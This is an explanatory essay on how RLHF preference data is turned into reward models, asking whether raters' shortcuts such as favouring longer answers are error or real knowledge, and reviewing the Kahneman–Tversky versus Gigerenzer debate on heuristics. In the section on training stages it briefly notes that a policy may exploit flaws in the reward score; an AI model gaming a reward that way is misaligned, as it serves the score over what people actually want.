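# Rater heuristics in preference data: knowledge about the world or error to be removed

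## What is preference data, and what would it mean for a rater's shortcut to be noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most raters are people, though developers also use AI models. Preference data is a collection of these judgments, each with a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. Developers gather many thousands of them and use them to make the model more likely to give the kind of answers raters pick.

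Raters seldom have the time or knowledge to examine everything in two answers, so they rely on heuristics, or shortcuts, which are rules of judgment that use only part of the available information. For example, a rater may favour the longer answer, treating length as a cue, an observable feature used to infer something harder to observe, such as accuracy. Psychologists disagree about whether such shortcuts are errors. The disagreement matters in practice because developers often try to remove the effects of shortcuts on trained models.

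### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness nobody can write down the one correct answer. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so in the second stage raters compare answers that models have produced, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score for a given answer to a given prompt. In the third stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring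 answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the score only approximates what people want and a policy trained without this limit may exploit the score's flaws.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but it assumes the same statistical link between quality and choice. Developers can do without raters where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but there is no such program for tone, helpfulness or most advice.

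Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A rater compared two models' answers to a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also much longer and more careful in tone. The record doesn't show which of these qualities influenced the rater.

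Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes raters marking their choice on a scale, for instance from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Before training, developers commonly reduce this mark to a win for one answer, which discards how strongly the rater preferred it. A rater only has to prefer the winning answer to the other one, so both may be wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry model

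To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how the quality of two answers affects the choice between them. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely the rater's choices follow those scores. If A scores one point more than B, the rater picks A 50% of the time when β = 0, 62% when β = 0.5, 73% when β = 1, and 95% when β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking A approaches 100%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

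Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter: add ten points to every answer and the predictions stay the same. Doubling every score while halving β changes nothing either, so developers can fix β, commonly at 1, and let the scores stretch or shrink to fit. (Direct preference optimisation also has a parameter called β, but that one governs how far the policy may move from its starting point.)

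The randomness in the formula can be interpreted as error in the rater's perception. If the rater perceives the true difference in score plus a random disturbance, picks A whenever the sum is above zero, and the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the derivation with the scale of the disturbance fixed at one. The disturbance is centred on zero and has the same spread for every pair, whatever the answers look like. On this account, a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer does so by chance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) states that fixing β assumes uniform random noise in place of systematic bias.

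*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential use of the method, adjusted the plain formula to account for persistent rater error. Contractors compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, but people keep making some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This changes the expected rate of error but still treats the errors as random, with no systematic preference for one kind of clip.

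Random errors are tolerable because they average out. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend from the noiseless runs still held, with a slightly looser fit.

A lean in one direction behaves quite differently. Suppose raters add a bonus b to whichever answer is longer, so that

P(longer preferred) = logistic(β(r(longer) − r(shorter) + b)).

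Suppose β is 1, the shorter answer is better by half a point, and the bonus b for the longer answer is one point. Without the bonus, 38% of raters would pick the longer answer. With it, 62% do. Asking ten thousand more raters would only make the estimate of 62% more precise. Because the standard formula has no term for b, the fitting procedure includes it in the scores, and the reward model rates the longer answer half a point above the shorter one even though it is half a point worse.

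An experiment by Horter and colleagues illustrates that choosing another fixed β does not help. They took questions with known answers and simulated raters who preferred an answer typical of a known fallacy three times out of four. Language models trained on these choices with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 42% for the same model before this training. When the researchers instead lowered β for each choice that an AI judge flagged as possibly biased, the trained model was correct 68% of the time. The bonus b was an error in this experiment because the researchers knew the right answers and built the data so that the raters mostly missed them. With ordinary preference data, the mathematics doesn't show whether b is a mistake.

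### Two minutes and a medical question

Suppose a rater with no specialist knowledge has two minutes to compare two answers. The question is about the dose of a common medicine and what to do after missing one. One answer is 120 words long and the other is 300. Reading both takes most of the two minutes, so the rater has little time to look anything up. The rater picks the longer answer.

The case is invented but not far-fetched. Raters for *HREF* (2024), a project on evaluating how well models follow instructions, spent about 180 seconds on each comparison, with a standard deviation of 79, so two minutes is quick but nothing unusual. Harder material takes longer: for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult prompts and long answers, a simple choice between two answers took about 419 seconds. Commercial raters may not get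 that long. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes a Bloomberg report on contractors who assessed answers about subjects from medication doses to state laws, without specific expertise and with deadlines as short as three minutes. Later contractors on Google's Gemini model reportedly received an instruction to stop skipping prompts outside their field and to rate the parts they understood, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. (Neither account establishes that these ratings went into a reward model.)

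More time might not have helped the rater. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which members of the public rated medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, which suggests that many raters cannot tell whether a medical answer is accurate. The study provides no evidence on whether raters use length as a cue, because participants scored answers one at a time and the groups of answers did not differ significantly in length.

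### Four readings of one choice

At least four explanations fit what the rater did.

The rater's choice of the longer answer may have been a random slip. Their attention may have lapsed, or the answers may have seemed so close that they could have chosen either. Raters do waver like this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A rater who picks a favourite 80% of the time, independently on each day, would show the same 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²). The sample is tiny, but the inconsistency is clear. If the choice was only a random slip, the remedy is to collect more labels or trust each one less, and there is no need to correct for length.

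The shortcut could also be a systematic error. A rater may prefer a 300-word answer to a medical question because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, even though the extra 180 words add nothing true or useful. Other raters will err in the same direction, so collecting more labels reinforces the mistake. Correcting it requires debiasing, which means changing the data, the training or the scores so that the reward model relies less on length.

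But the rater may also have reasoned sensibly. Suppose that in the medical writing they have read, longer answers have more often given the right dose and mentioned the exceptions. Then length is evidence about a quality the rater can't check, and relying on it is reasonable even if it leads to the wrong choice for this pair. If so, a developer should keep that evidence, weight it by how reliable it is, and let a doctor's verdict on the dose override it where one is available.

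Or perhaps the rater simply likes longer answers, and would pick the 300-word answer even after a doctor had vouched for both. This preference doesn't depend on a belief about accuracy, so there is no mistaken belief to correct. Subtracting it would overrule the person whose wishes the data is meant to capture, a risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge in their method. But a policy that serves millions of people need not adopt one rater's taste. Handling this case means deciding whose tastes count, and perhaps training separate reward models for different people.

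In all four cases, the label records the same prompt, the same two answers, and the choice of the longer one. Training on it raises the longer answer's score and lowers the shorter one's, and the size of the change doesn't depend on which explanation is true. More than one explanation can apply to a single choice, since a rater can like long answers, have some reason to trust them, and still trust them too much.

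If longer answers win well over half of a great many comparisons, pure slips cannot explain it, but error, inference and taste all remain possible because each would produce a positive b. Asking the same rater again does not distinguish them either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency, whether or not the developer meant that by the word. They also found that one rater scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, which looks like pure noise. But in a second dataset, the less consistent raters judged content to be about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent ones did, and a difference like that does not average out.

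Developers can easily extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater a separate β, letting β vary with the type of prompt, or adding a term for length. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar objection and accept that such extensions exist, but hold that adding parameters does not turn responses that need different treatment into one kind of thing. The medical example supports their view. A length term might measure b quite accurately, but the developer would still have to decide whether to subtract it. If b is error, subtracting it improves the reward model. If b is inference, subtracting it discards the only evidence the rater had about the dose. If b is taste, the measurement cannot settle whether to subtract it.

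When raters favour an answer for its length, neat layout or confident tone, are they using real knowledge of how those features correlate with quality? If so, does debiasing the preference data remove that knowledge along with the error?

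## Why do psychologists disagree about whether mental shortcuts are errors?

The argument over whether shortcuts are errors began with experiments on how people judge probability, long before anyone collected preference data. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people rely on a few heuristics that are generally useful but sometimes cause large, predictable errors. For example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This makes sense because farther objects in any one scene look more blurred, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Psychologists call the research programme that grew out of this article "heuristics and biases".

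### Answering an easier question

In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. The researchers told one set of participants that the group contained 70 engineers and a second set that it contained 30. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a description equal the starting odds multiplied by a factor for how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. The starting odds were 70 to 30 for the first set and 30 to 70 for the second, so the first set's odds should have been (70/30)², or about 5.4, times as high for every description. But the two sets gave nearly the same answers. Both put the chance at 50% for "Dick", whose description contained nothing relevant to his job. When they had no description, participants correctly answered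 70% or 30%.

Tversky and Kahneman explained that people were judging how closely each description resembled a typical engineer, a heuristic they named representativeness. Resemblance doesn't depend on how many engineers there are, so the 70 and the 30 didn't affect people's judgments. Kahneman returned to these problems in his 2002 Nobel lecture, using an analysis he had developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. They called the process attribute substitution. People who face a hard question (how probable is it that this man is an engineer?) answer an easier one (how much does he resemble an engineer?), often without noticing the switch.

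### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students picked the feminist bank teller.

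That answer breaks the conjunction rule of probability:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) ≤ P(teller).

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those 20 are feminists, there are still fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Researchers can therefore detect a mistake without knowing how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, which nobody could know because she is invented.

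In another version, participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. Doctoral students in decision science with several advanced statistics courses ranked the conjunction above "bank teller" 85% of the time, about as often as students with no training. The average rankings by probability correlated at 0.98 with another group's rankings by resemblance. Practising physicians did no better with problems from their own field. Given a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they usually ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis", and they made the same error 91% of the time across five such problems. Training did help when the format made the comparison obvious. When graduate students with several statistics courses rated the two statements directly, only 36% made the error.

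Tversky and Kahneman called a judgment a "fallacy" when most people who made it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real conceptual mistake and should have known better. Most physicians who discussed their answers afterwards appeared surprised and dismayed.

### Gigerenzer's objections

Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that he had misrepresented their position and ignored evidence. Gigerenzer (1996) responded in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

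Gigerenzer doubted that the conjunction rule was the right norm for the Linda problem. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens over a long series of cases, so for them it has no meaning for one woman who either is or isn't a bank teller. Gigerenzer (2001) adds that a question about a single case doesn't specify which group of cases to count, and people fill one in for themselves. Kahneman and Tversky called his position "normative agnosticism" and found it far too permissive. They argued that the conjunction rule needs no numbers, because "teller" is true whenever "teller and feminist" is true. They also cited bets with a hypothetical $10 prize, in which 56% of students preferred to bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller. In a game with dice and a real $25 prize, 65% made the equivalent choice. A bet on "teller" wins whenever a bet on "teller and feminist"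 wins, and can also win when that bet loses, so betting on "teller and feminist" is worse whatever a person thinks probability means.

The bets answer the frequentist objection fairly well. But *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a later analysis of the dispute, concludes that Gigerenzer's claim was milder than the one Kahneman and Tversky attacked. He complained that researchers had assumed which norms applied without arguing for them, but he did not deny that norms for single cases exist.

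Gigerenzer had a better case on wording. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" can suggest that the first means a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Someone who reads it that way can rank the second option as more probable without breaking the rules of probability. Gigerenzer cites studies in which 20 to 50% of participants seem to have read it that way.

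Tversky and Kahneman had already tested this reading in 1983. They asked participants to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read the statements as alternatives, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When they replaced "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. In the medical study, 60 of 62 physicians said they had assumed a listed symptom was one of the patient's symptoms, rather than the only one. So misreading probably accounts for part of the Linda result, but hardly all of it.

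Asking for counts has a larger effect. In a 1983 problem about a health survey, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate fell to 25%, or to 11% if participants first estimated how many were over 55. According to Gigerenzer, counts reduce the error rate in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less.

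Kahneman and Tversky replied that counts help people notice that one group contains the other. If so, counts shouldn't help anyone who sees only one of the two questions. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description and estimate how many were bank tellers, how many were feminist bank tellers, or both numbers. Of those who estimated both, 64% obeyed the rule by giving a number for feminist bank tellers no higher than their number for bank tellers. Among students who estimated only one, the median answer was 13–20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

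Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the second comparison had contradicted themselves, because each person gave only one of the two numbers. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. For someone who wants to use the estimates, their point seems stronger, because the two medians cannot both be accurate. Neither side disputes that counts help when people see both questions, but they disagree about why. Gigerenzer complained that saying counts make the answer "transparent" only restates the result.

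### Which questions to ask

For preference data, the most useful part of the exchange concerns how researchers choose their questions. When asked whether New York or Rome is further south, many people say Rome because it is warmer, but the answer is New York. Temperature is usually an excellent cue to latitude, so it has high cue validity, which is how often a cue is right when it points to one of the two options.

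Suppose a cue has a validity of 80%, and a person who relies on it reports being 80% confident each time. On pairs of cities drawn at random, the person's confidence matches their accuracy. If a researcher instead picks questions with surprising answers, so that the cue fails in half of them, the person uses the same rule and reports the same confidence but is right only 50% of the time, and so looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

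Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that overconfidence of this kind disappeared when they drew questions at random, for instance from all the large cities in a region. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that picking surprising questions can create a false impression of overconfidence. But they cited other experiments with random pairs in which slightly harder questions still produced considerable overconfidence, and studies of people forecasting recessions and bridge tournaments, where no researcher selects the cases. They also asked what would count as a representative set of questions about a subject like politics. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) cites a later analysis of 130 studies that found this type of overconfidence almost entirely in those with selected questions. That analysis favours him on the average result, but it doesn't show how to define the right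 set of questions for politics.

Tversky and Kahneman's well-known study of letters raises the same problem. They asked people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first, apparently because words are easier to recall by their first letter. All five are more common in third place, which is unusual for a consonant. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the study with all the consonants, people's judgments followed the real frequencies closely and the bias did not appear.

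Tversky and Kahneman said that they built their conjunction problems to elicit errors, and that the results do not measure how common such errors are. They studied errors to learn how people think, much as others study visual illusions to understand perception. Their experiments are good evidence that people substitute resemblance for probability, but weak evidence about how often this misleads them in ordinary life.

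Experience with realistic cases does not guarantee good judgment either. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the right answer each time. One of the two diseases was three times as common as the other. Participants then estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

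### Consistent or accurate

Psychologists evaluate judgments by two standards. Coherence requires a person's judgments, taken together, to obey the rules of logic and probability, while correspondence requires them to match the facts.

The two are connected. Let a be someone's estimate of the share of women like Linda who are bank tellers, and c the estimate for feminist bank tellers, with c greater than a. Let t and f be the true shares, so that f cannot exceed t. Then

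|c − f| + |a − t| ≥ (c − f) + (t − a) = (c − a) + (t − f) ≥ c − a.

The errors in the two estimates therefore add up to at least the size of the contradiction. In the Stanford experiment, the medians were at most 20 and more than 50, so the combined error was more than 30 women in 1,000. This calculation doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Consistent estimates can also be far off, as they surely would be if someone thought that 900 of the 1,000 women were bank tellers and 800 were feminist bank tellers.

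People often associate heuristics and biases research with coherence and Gigerenzer with correspondence, which is roughly right, but Tversky and Kahneman used both standards. In 1974 they wrote that internal consistency "is not enough", since a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads could hold consistent beliefs. Many of their experiments compared estimates with measured facts. In one, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. However, the probability of a single event often can't be checked against a fact, which leaves coherence as the only test.

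Gigerenzer's standard comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who used the term "bounded rationality" for how people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Simon compared behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and its environment as the other, and held that researchers have to study both to explain behaviour. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) complains that economists came to use Simon's term for finding the best option under constraints, while psychologists used it for irrationality. He therefore adopted the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a heuristic and an environment. An environment here is the population of cases a judge meets, including the statistical relations between cues and the truth in those cases. By this standard, a heuristic is rational to the extent that it does well in its environment, and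 some heuristics do better than methods that use more information.

If incoherence were harmful in itself, it should leave people worse off. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched the literature for evidence of such harm. In over 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), they found no case of anyone losing money by paying repeatedly to trade around the circle. Gigerenzer grants that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that incoherence is harmless.

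### The bias bias

Gigerenzer accuses researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

His best example is the "hot hand" in basketball, a spell in which a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Players and coaches believe in it. In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players at Cornell take 100 shots each. They assumed that without a hot hand, a player with a 50% chance of making each shot would make half the shots that followed a run of hits. The results fitted chance for all but one player, and they concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

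But that assumption was wrong for short records. If you toss a fair coin four times, six of the 16 possible sequences include a toss that follows two heads in a row. The share of heads among those tosses is 100% in two of the six sequences, 50% in one and zero in three, which averages about 42%. A player who hits 50% of the time after a streak is therefore beating chance. When the economists Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the original data with the right baseline, they found that a streak raised performance by about 11 percentage points. Players may still exaggerate the effect, but it is real, and researchers had treated it as a superstition for some 30 years.

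Random error can also look like bias. In a study of 41 causes of death, students seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Noisy estimates produce that pattern without any bias, because guesses for the most extreme true values tend to be less extreme. When researchers in a later replication predicted the true numbers from the guesses instead of the guesses from the true numbers, the apparent bias reversed.

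The defence of heuristics also has a weakness, as another of Gigerenzer's examples shows. People think that a coin is more likely to produce heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. In exactly three tosses, the two are equally likely. Gigerenzer points out that in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears at least once in four of the 16 possible sequences, and heads-heads-heads in only three. He is right that the intuition is correct whenever the series of tosses is finite and longer than the string. But someone asked about exactly three tosses still gets the answer wrong, and the defence works only if they were thinking of a longer series.

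A sympathetic critic can defend almost any mistake by finding a question it would have answered correctly, or an environment in which the rule behind it works. Critics who may choose the environment afterwards can therefore use ecological rationality to excuse almost any error. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 against explaining errors away with interpretations that the people who made the errors would reject. Gigerenzer agrees that anyone making a claim about a heuristic's rationality has to state the conditions under which it holds. To test such a claim fairly, a researcher has to choose the population of cases before counting how often the heuristic succeeds.

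Gigerenzer objects that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics can be made to fit any result. When people neglect background frequencies, he says, researchers credit representativeness, and when people give them too much weight, researchers credit anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured separately, by having one group rank outcomes by resemblance and another rank them by probability. This method works for the Linda problem, but it doesn't predict which heuristic people will use in a new problem.

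### How deep the disagreement goes

The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, who named the dispute the "rationality wars" in 2002, thought the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. As Gigerenzer describes their view, one camp calls the glass of human rationality half empty and the other calls it half full, and the only open question is how often people depart from the rules. He replies that they missed the point, because the camps disagree about what good reasoning is.

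The philosophers have a reasonable argument about the experiments. Both camps accept that heuristics often work, that people sometimes make serious mistakes with them, and that the form of a question matters a great deal. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein later studied when expert intuition deserves trust. But Gigerenzer seems right that more data on the Linda problem would not settle whether a harmless inconsistency is an error.

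In his retrospective, Gigerenzer assigns logic and probability theory to "small worlds", the statistician Leonard Savage's term for situations such as roulette, where a person knows every possible outcome and its consequences in advance. Outside small worlds, he argues, good judgment often depends on heuristics. He adds that ecological rationality is compatible with logic, because it includes the study of where Bayes' rule works well, for instance where the world is stable enough for the past to be a guide. Gigerenzer calls himself a contestant in this dispute, and he treats his opponents' evidence more harshly than his own.

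### What would make a preference label wrong?

By the standard of coherence, the label from the rater who picks a 300-word answer about a medicine over a 120-word one cannot be an error on its own, because a contradiction takes at least two judgments. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made an error somewhere, and so has one who changes their mind when the same two answers appear in the opposite order.

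The Linda problem suggests a further test, in which raters compare a short answer with a longer one that repeats all its claims and adds a few more. The longer answer cannot be more likely to be entirely true, so a rater who judges it more likely to be free of mistakes has broken the conjunction rule.

Calling it the *better* answer is another matter. Tversky and Kahneman themselves suggested that the expected value of a message is its value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. If the short answer is worth 1 and has a 90% chance of being right, its expected value is 0.9. If the long one is worth 1.5 and has an 80% chance, its expected value is 1.2, and a rater can consistently prefer it. (This formula counts a false message as worthless. A wrong dose is worse than worthless, so for medical answers a developer would have to subtract something for the harm.)

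A label is an error by the standard of correspondence if the answer the rater rejected was in fact better. For example, a rater might choose the longer of two answers, and a doctor might then find a wrong dose in it. But a fair test of the rater's rule covers the whole population of pairs that raters meet. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of every 100 such pairs. A rater who always picks it produces 30 wrong labels, but if they cannot check the dose, they may have no better rule. Gigerenzer would then call the shortcut ecologically rational. If a researcher tested it only on pairs chosen because the longer answer was worse, it would fail every time, just as temperature fails as a guide to whether New York or Rome is farther north.

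If raters simply like long answers, their preference can be inconsistent, but it can't be inaccurate. A developer can detect inconsistency from the labels alone if raters judge some answers more than once. To check the labels' accuracy, the developer needs an independent measure of quality and must decide in advance which pairs to count.

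## When does ignoring information make a judgment more accurate?

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes less-is-more effects, cases in which using less information gives more accurate judgments even when the extra information takes no time or effort to get. The paper argues that more information or computation lowers accuracy past some point, not that less is always better. If so, a rater who picks the longer answer because there is no time to check the dose may seem to be trading accuracy for speed, but a rater with unlimited time would not always do better by considering more. To test the idea, Gigerenzer and his colleagues wrote heuristics as algorithms that a computer can run.

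### Two rules and a pair of cities

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two objects scores higher on something the judge can't observe. It uses cues that each object either has or lacks, and it has three parts:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that one object has and the other lacks.
3. Decision rule: choose the object that has it.

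If no cue separates the two objects, the judge guesses. The validity of cue i is

v_i = R_i / (R_i + W_i),

where R_i is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right object and W_i the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both objects have the cue, or neither does, don't count.

With tallying, an even simpler rule, the judge counts the cues in favour of each object, chooses the object with more, and guesses if there is a tie. Every cue is used and given the same weight. With take-the-best, the judge goes through the cues in order of importance and ignores the rest once one of them decides. Both rules require the judge to know which object each cue favours.

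The standard test case is guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The validities below come from all German cities with over 100,000 people in the early 1990s.

| Cue | Validity | Mönchengladbach | Mainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Football team in the top league | 87% | yes | no |
| State capital | 77% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | no | yes |

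Under take-the-best, the judge starts with "national capital", which doesn't separate the cities, and moves on to the football team, which does. The judge stops there and picks Mönchengladbach. Tallying picks Mainz, because two cues favour it and only one favours Mönchengladbach. Mönchengladbach had about 259,000 inhabitants and Mainz 179,000, so take-the-best is right. But Leverkusen had the same cue values as Mönchengladbach and only 161,000 inhabitants. If it replaces Mönchengladbach in the table, take-the-best is wrong and tallying is right, so a fair comparison of the rules requires a whole population of pairs.

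### Twenty data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that comparison in 1999 on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on multiple regression, the usual statistical method for such problems. Regression weights the cues so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known outcomes.

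The researchers measured how well each method fitted its training data and how well it predicted new cases. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages. They also include Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
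| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression had the best fit and then lost nine percentage points on new cases, while each of the other methods lost four. This surprised specialists. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win. Tallying had a longer history. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression weights and sometimes better, and distinguished colleagues told him that this was impossible. (His comparison was slightly uneven, because he tested regression on new data but not tallying. The 1999 study corrected that.)

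Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is small but well outside the margin of error, which was at most 0.4 points for either method on any one data set. Minimalist's result may be more informative. A judge who knows only which way the cues point, and relies on one picked almost at random, gets 65% right, against 50% for guessing. Knowing the order of the cues raises that 65% by six points, while carefully weighting all the cues raises it by only three.

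The figure of 2.4 cues includes only those that take-the-best used when making a choice. Somebody first had to work out the validity of every cue from the known cases, so the rule saves much less effort in learning than in judging.

### Bias, variance and noise

Why would a method that fits the known data better predict new data worse? Suppose a judge learns a rule from a sample of cases. A different sample would have led to a somewhat different rule. Statisticians split the average squared error of the resulting predictions into three parts:

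total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all the samples the judge might have drawn. Variance measures how far predictions from individual samples scatter around that average. Noise is variation in the outcomes that no rule could predict.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Let h be the true value, e the noise in the observed outcome, p the prediction from one sample and m the average prediction over all samples. The error is then

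(h + e) − p = (h − m) + (m − p) + e.

Squaring this and averaging gives the three parts. The cross terms disappear because m − p and e are independent and each average zero.

Suppose that a cue truly adds 3 points to an outcome, and that single observations of its effect scatter around 3 with a variance of 100. One judge always assumes the effect is 5. This judge has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, because the assumption is the same for every sample. A second judge averages n observations, which gives no bias and a variance of 100/n. With 10 observations, the second judge's expected squared error is 10, compared with 4 for the first. The two errors are equal at 25 observations, and at 100 the second judge's error falls to 1. Which judge is more accurate depends on how wrong the assumption is and how much data the second judge has.

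Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree four, best predicted the other days. In an artificial version where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree three, a degree-two curve predicted better than a degree-ten curve, even though only the degree-ten curve could match the true pattern.

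"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "heuristics and biases". It is a property of a learning method, averaged over samples, and a judge who reduces it may increase their total error. The formula applies to estimates of a quantity. In a choice between two objects, a biased estimate matters only if it reverses their order, so a crude rule can be somewhat biased and still choose correctly.

Low bias can't explain take-the-best's success, because practically all the rival methods can reproduce any pattern of choices it makes. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore looked at variance, using a "greedy" version of the rule. Plain take-the-best calculates each cue's validity from all the pairs that the cue separates. The greedy version picks the best cue, sets aside the pairs that cue decides, recalculates the validity of every other cue on the remaining pairs, and repeats. It takes account of overlap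 between cues and provably fits known data better, but it predicted worse than the plain rule on new German cities. Each recalculation uses fewer pairs, so the order of the cues depends more on chance features of the sample.

Managers often use an even cruder rule to tell active customers from lost ones, writing off anyone who has bought nothing for nine months. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) expect this rule to have high bias, but it has only one number to estimate. When Wübben and Wangenheim tested it in 2008, it identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more elaborate statistical model. Dividing money equally among funds requires no estimates. In a study of seven investment problems, 14 optimising methods with ten years of stock data did not consistently earn more than this equal split.

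### Knowing less about German cities

The recognition heuristic uses less information than any of these rules. A judge who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. *Models of Ecological Rationality* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2002) explains how ignorance can carry information. Few people know the size of a university's endowment, but newspapers mention rich universities more often, and people are more likely to recognise names they have seen in print. Recognising a university's name is therefore a cue to its wealth. The heuristic works only where ignorance is systematic in this way.

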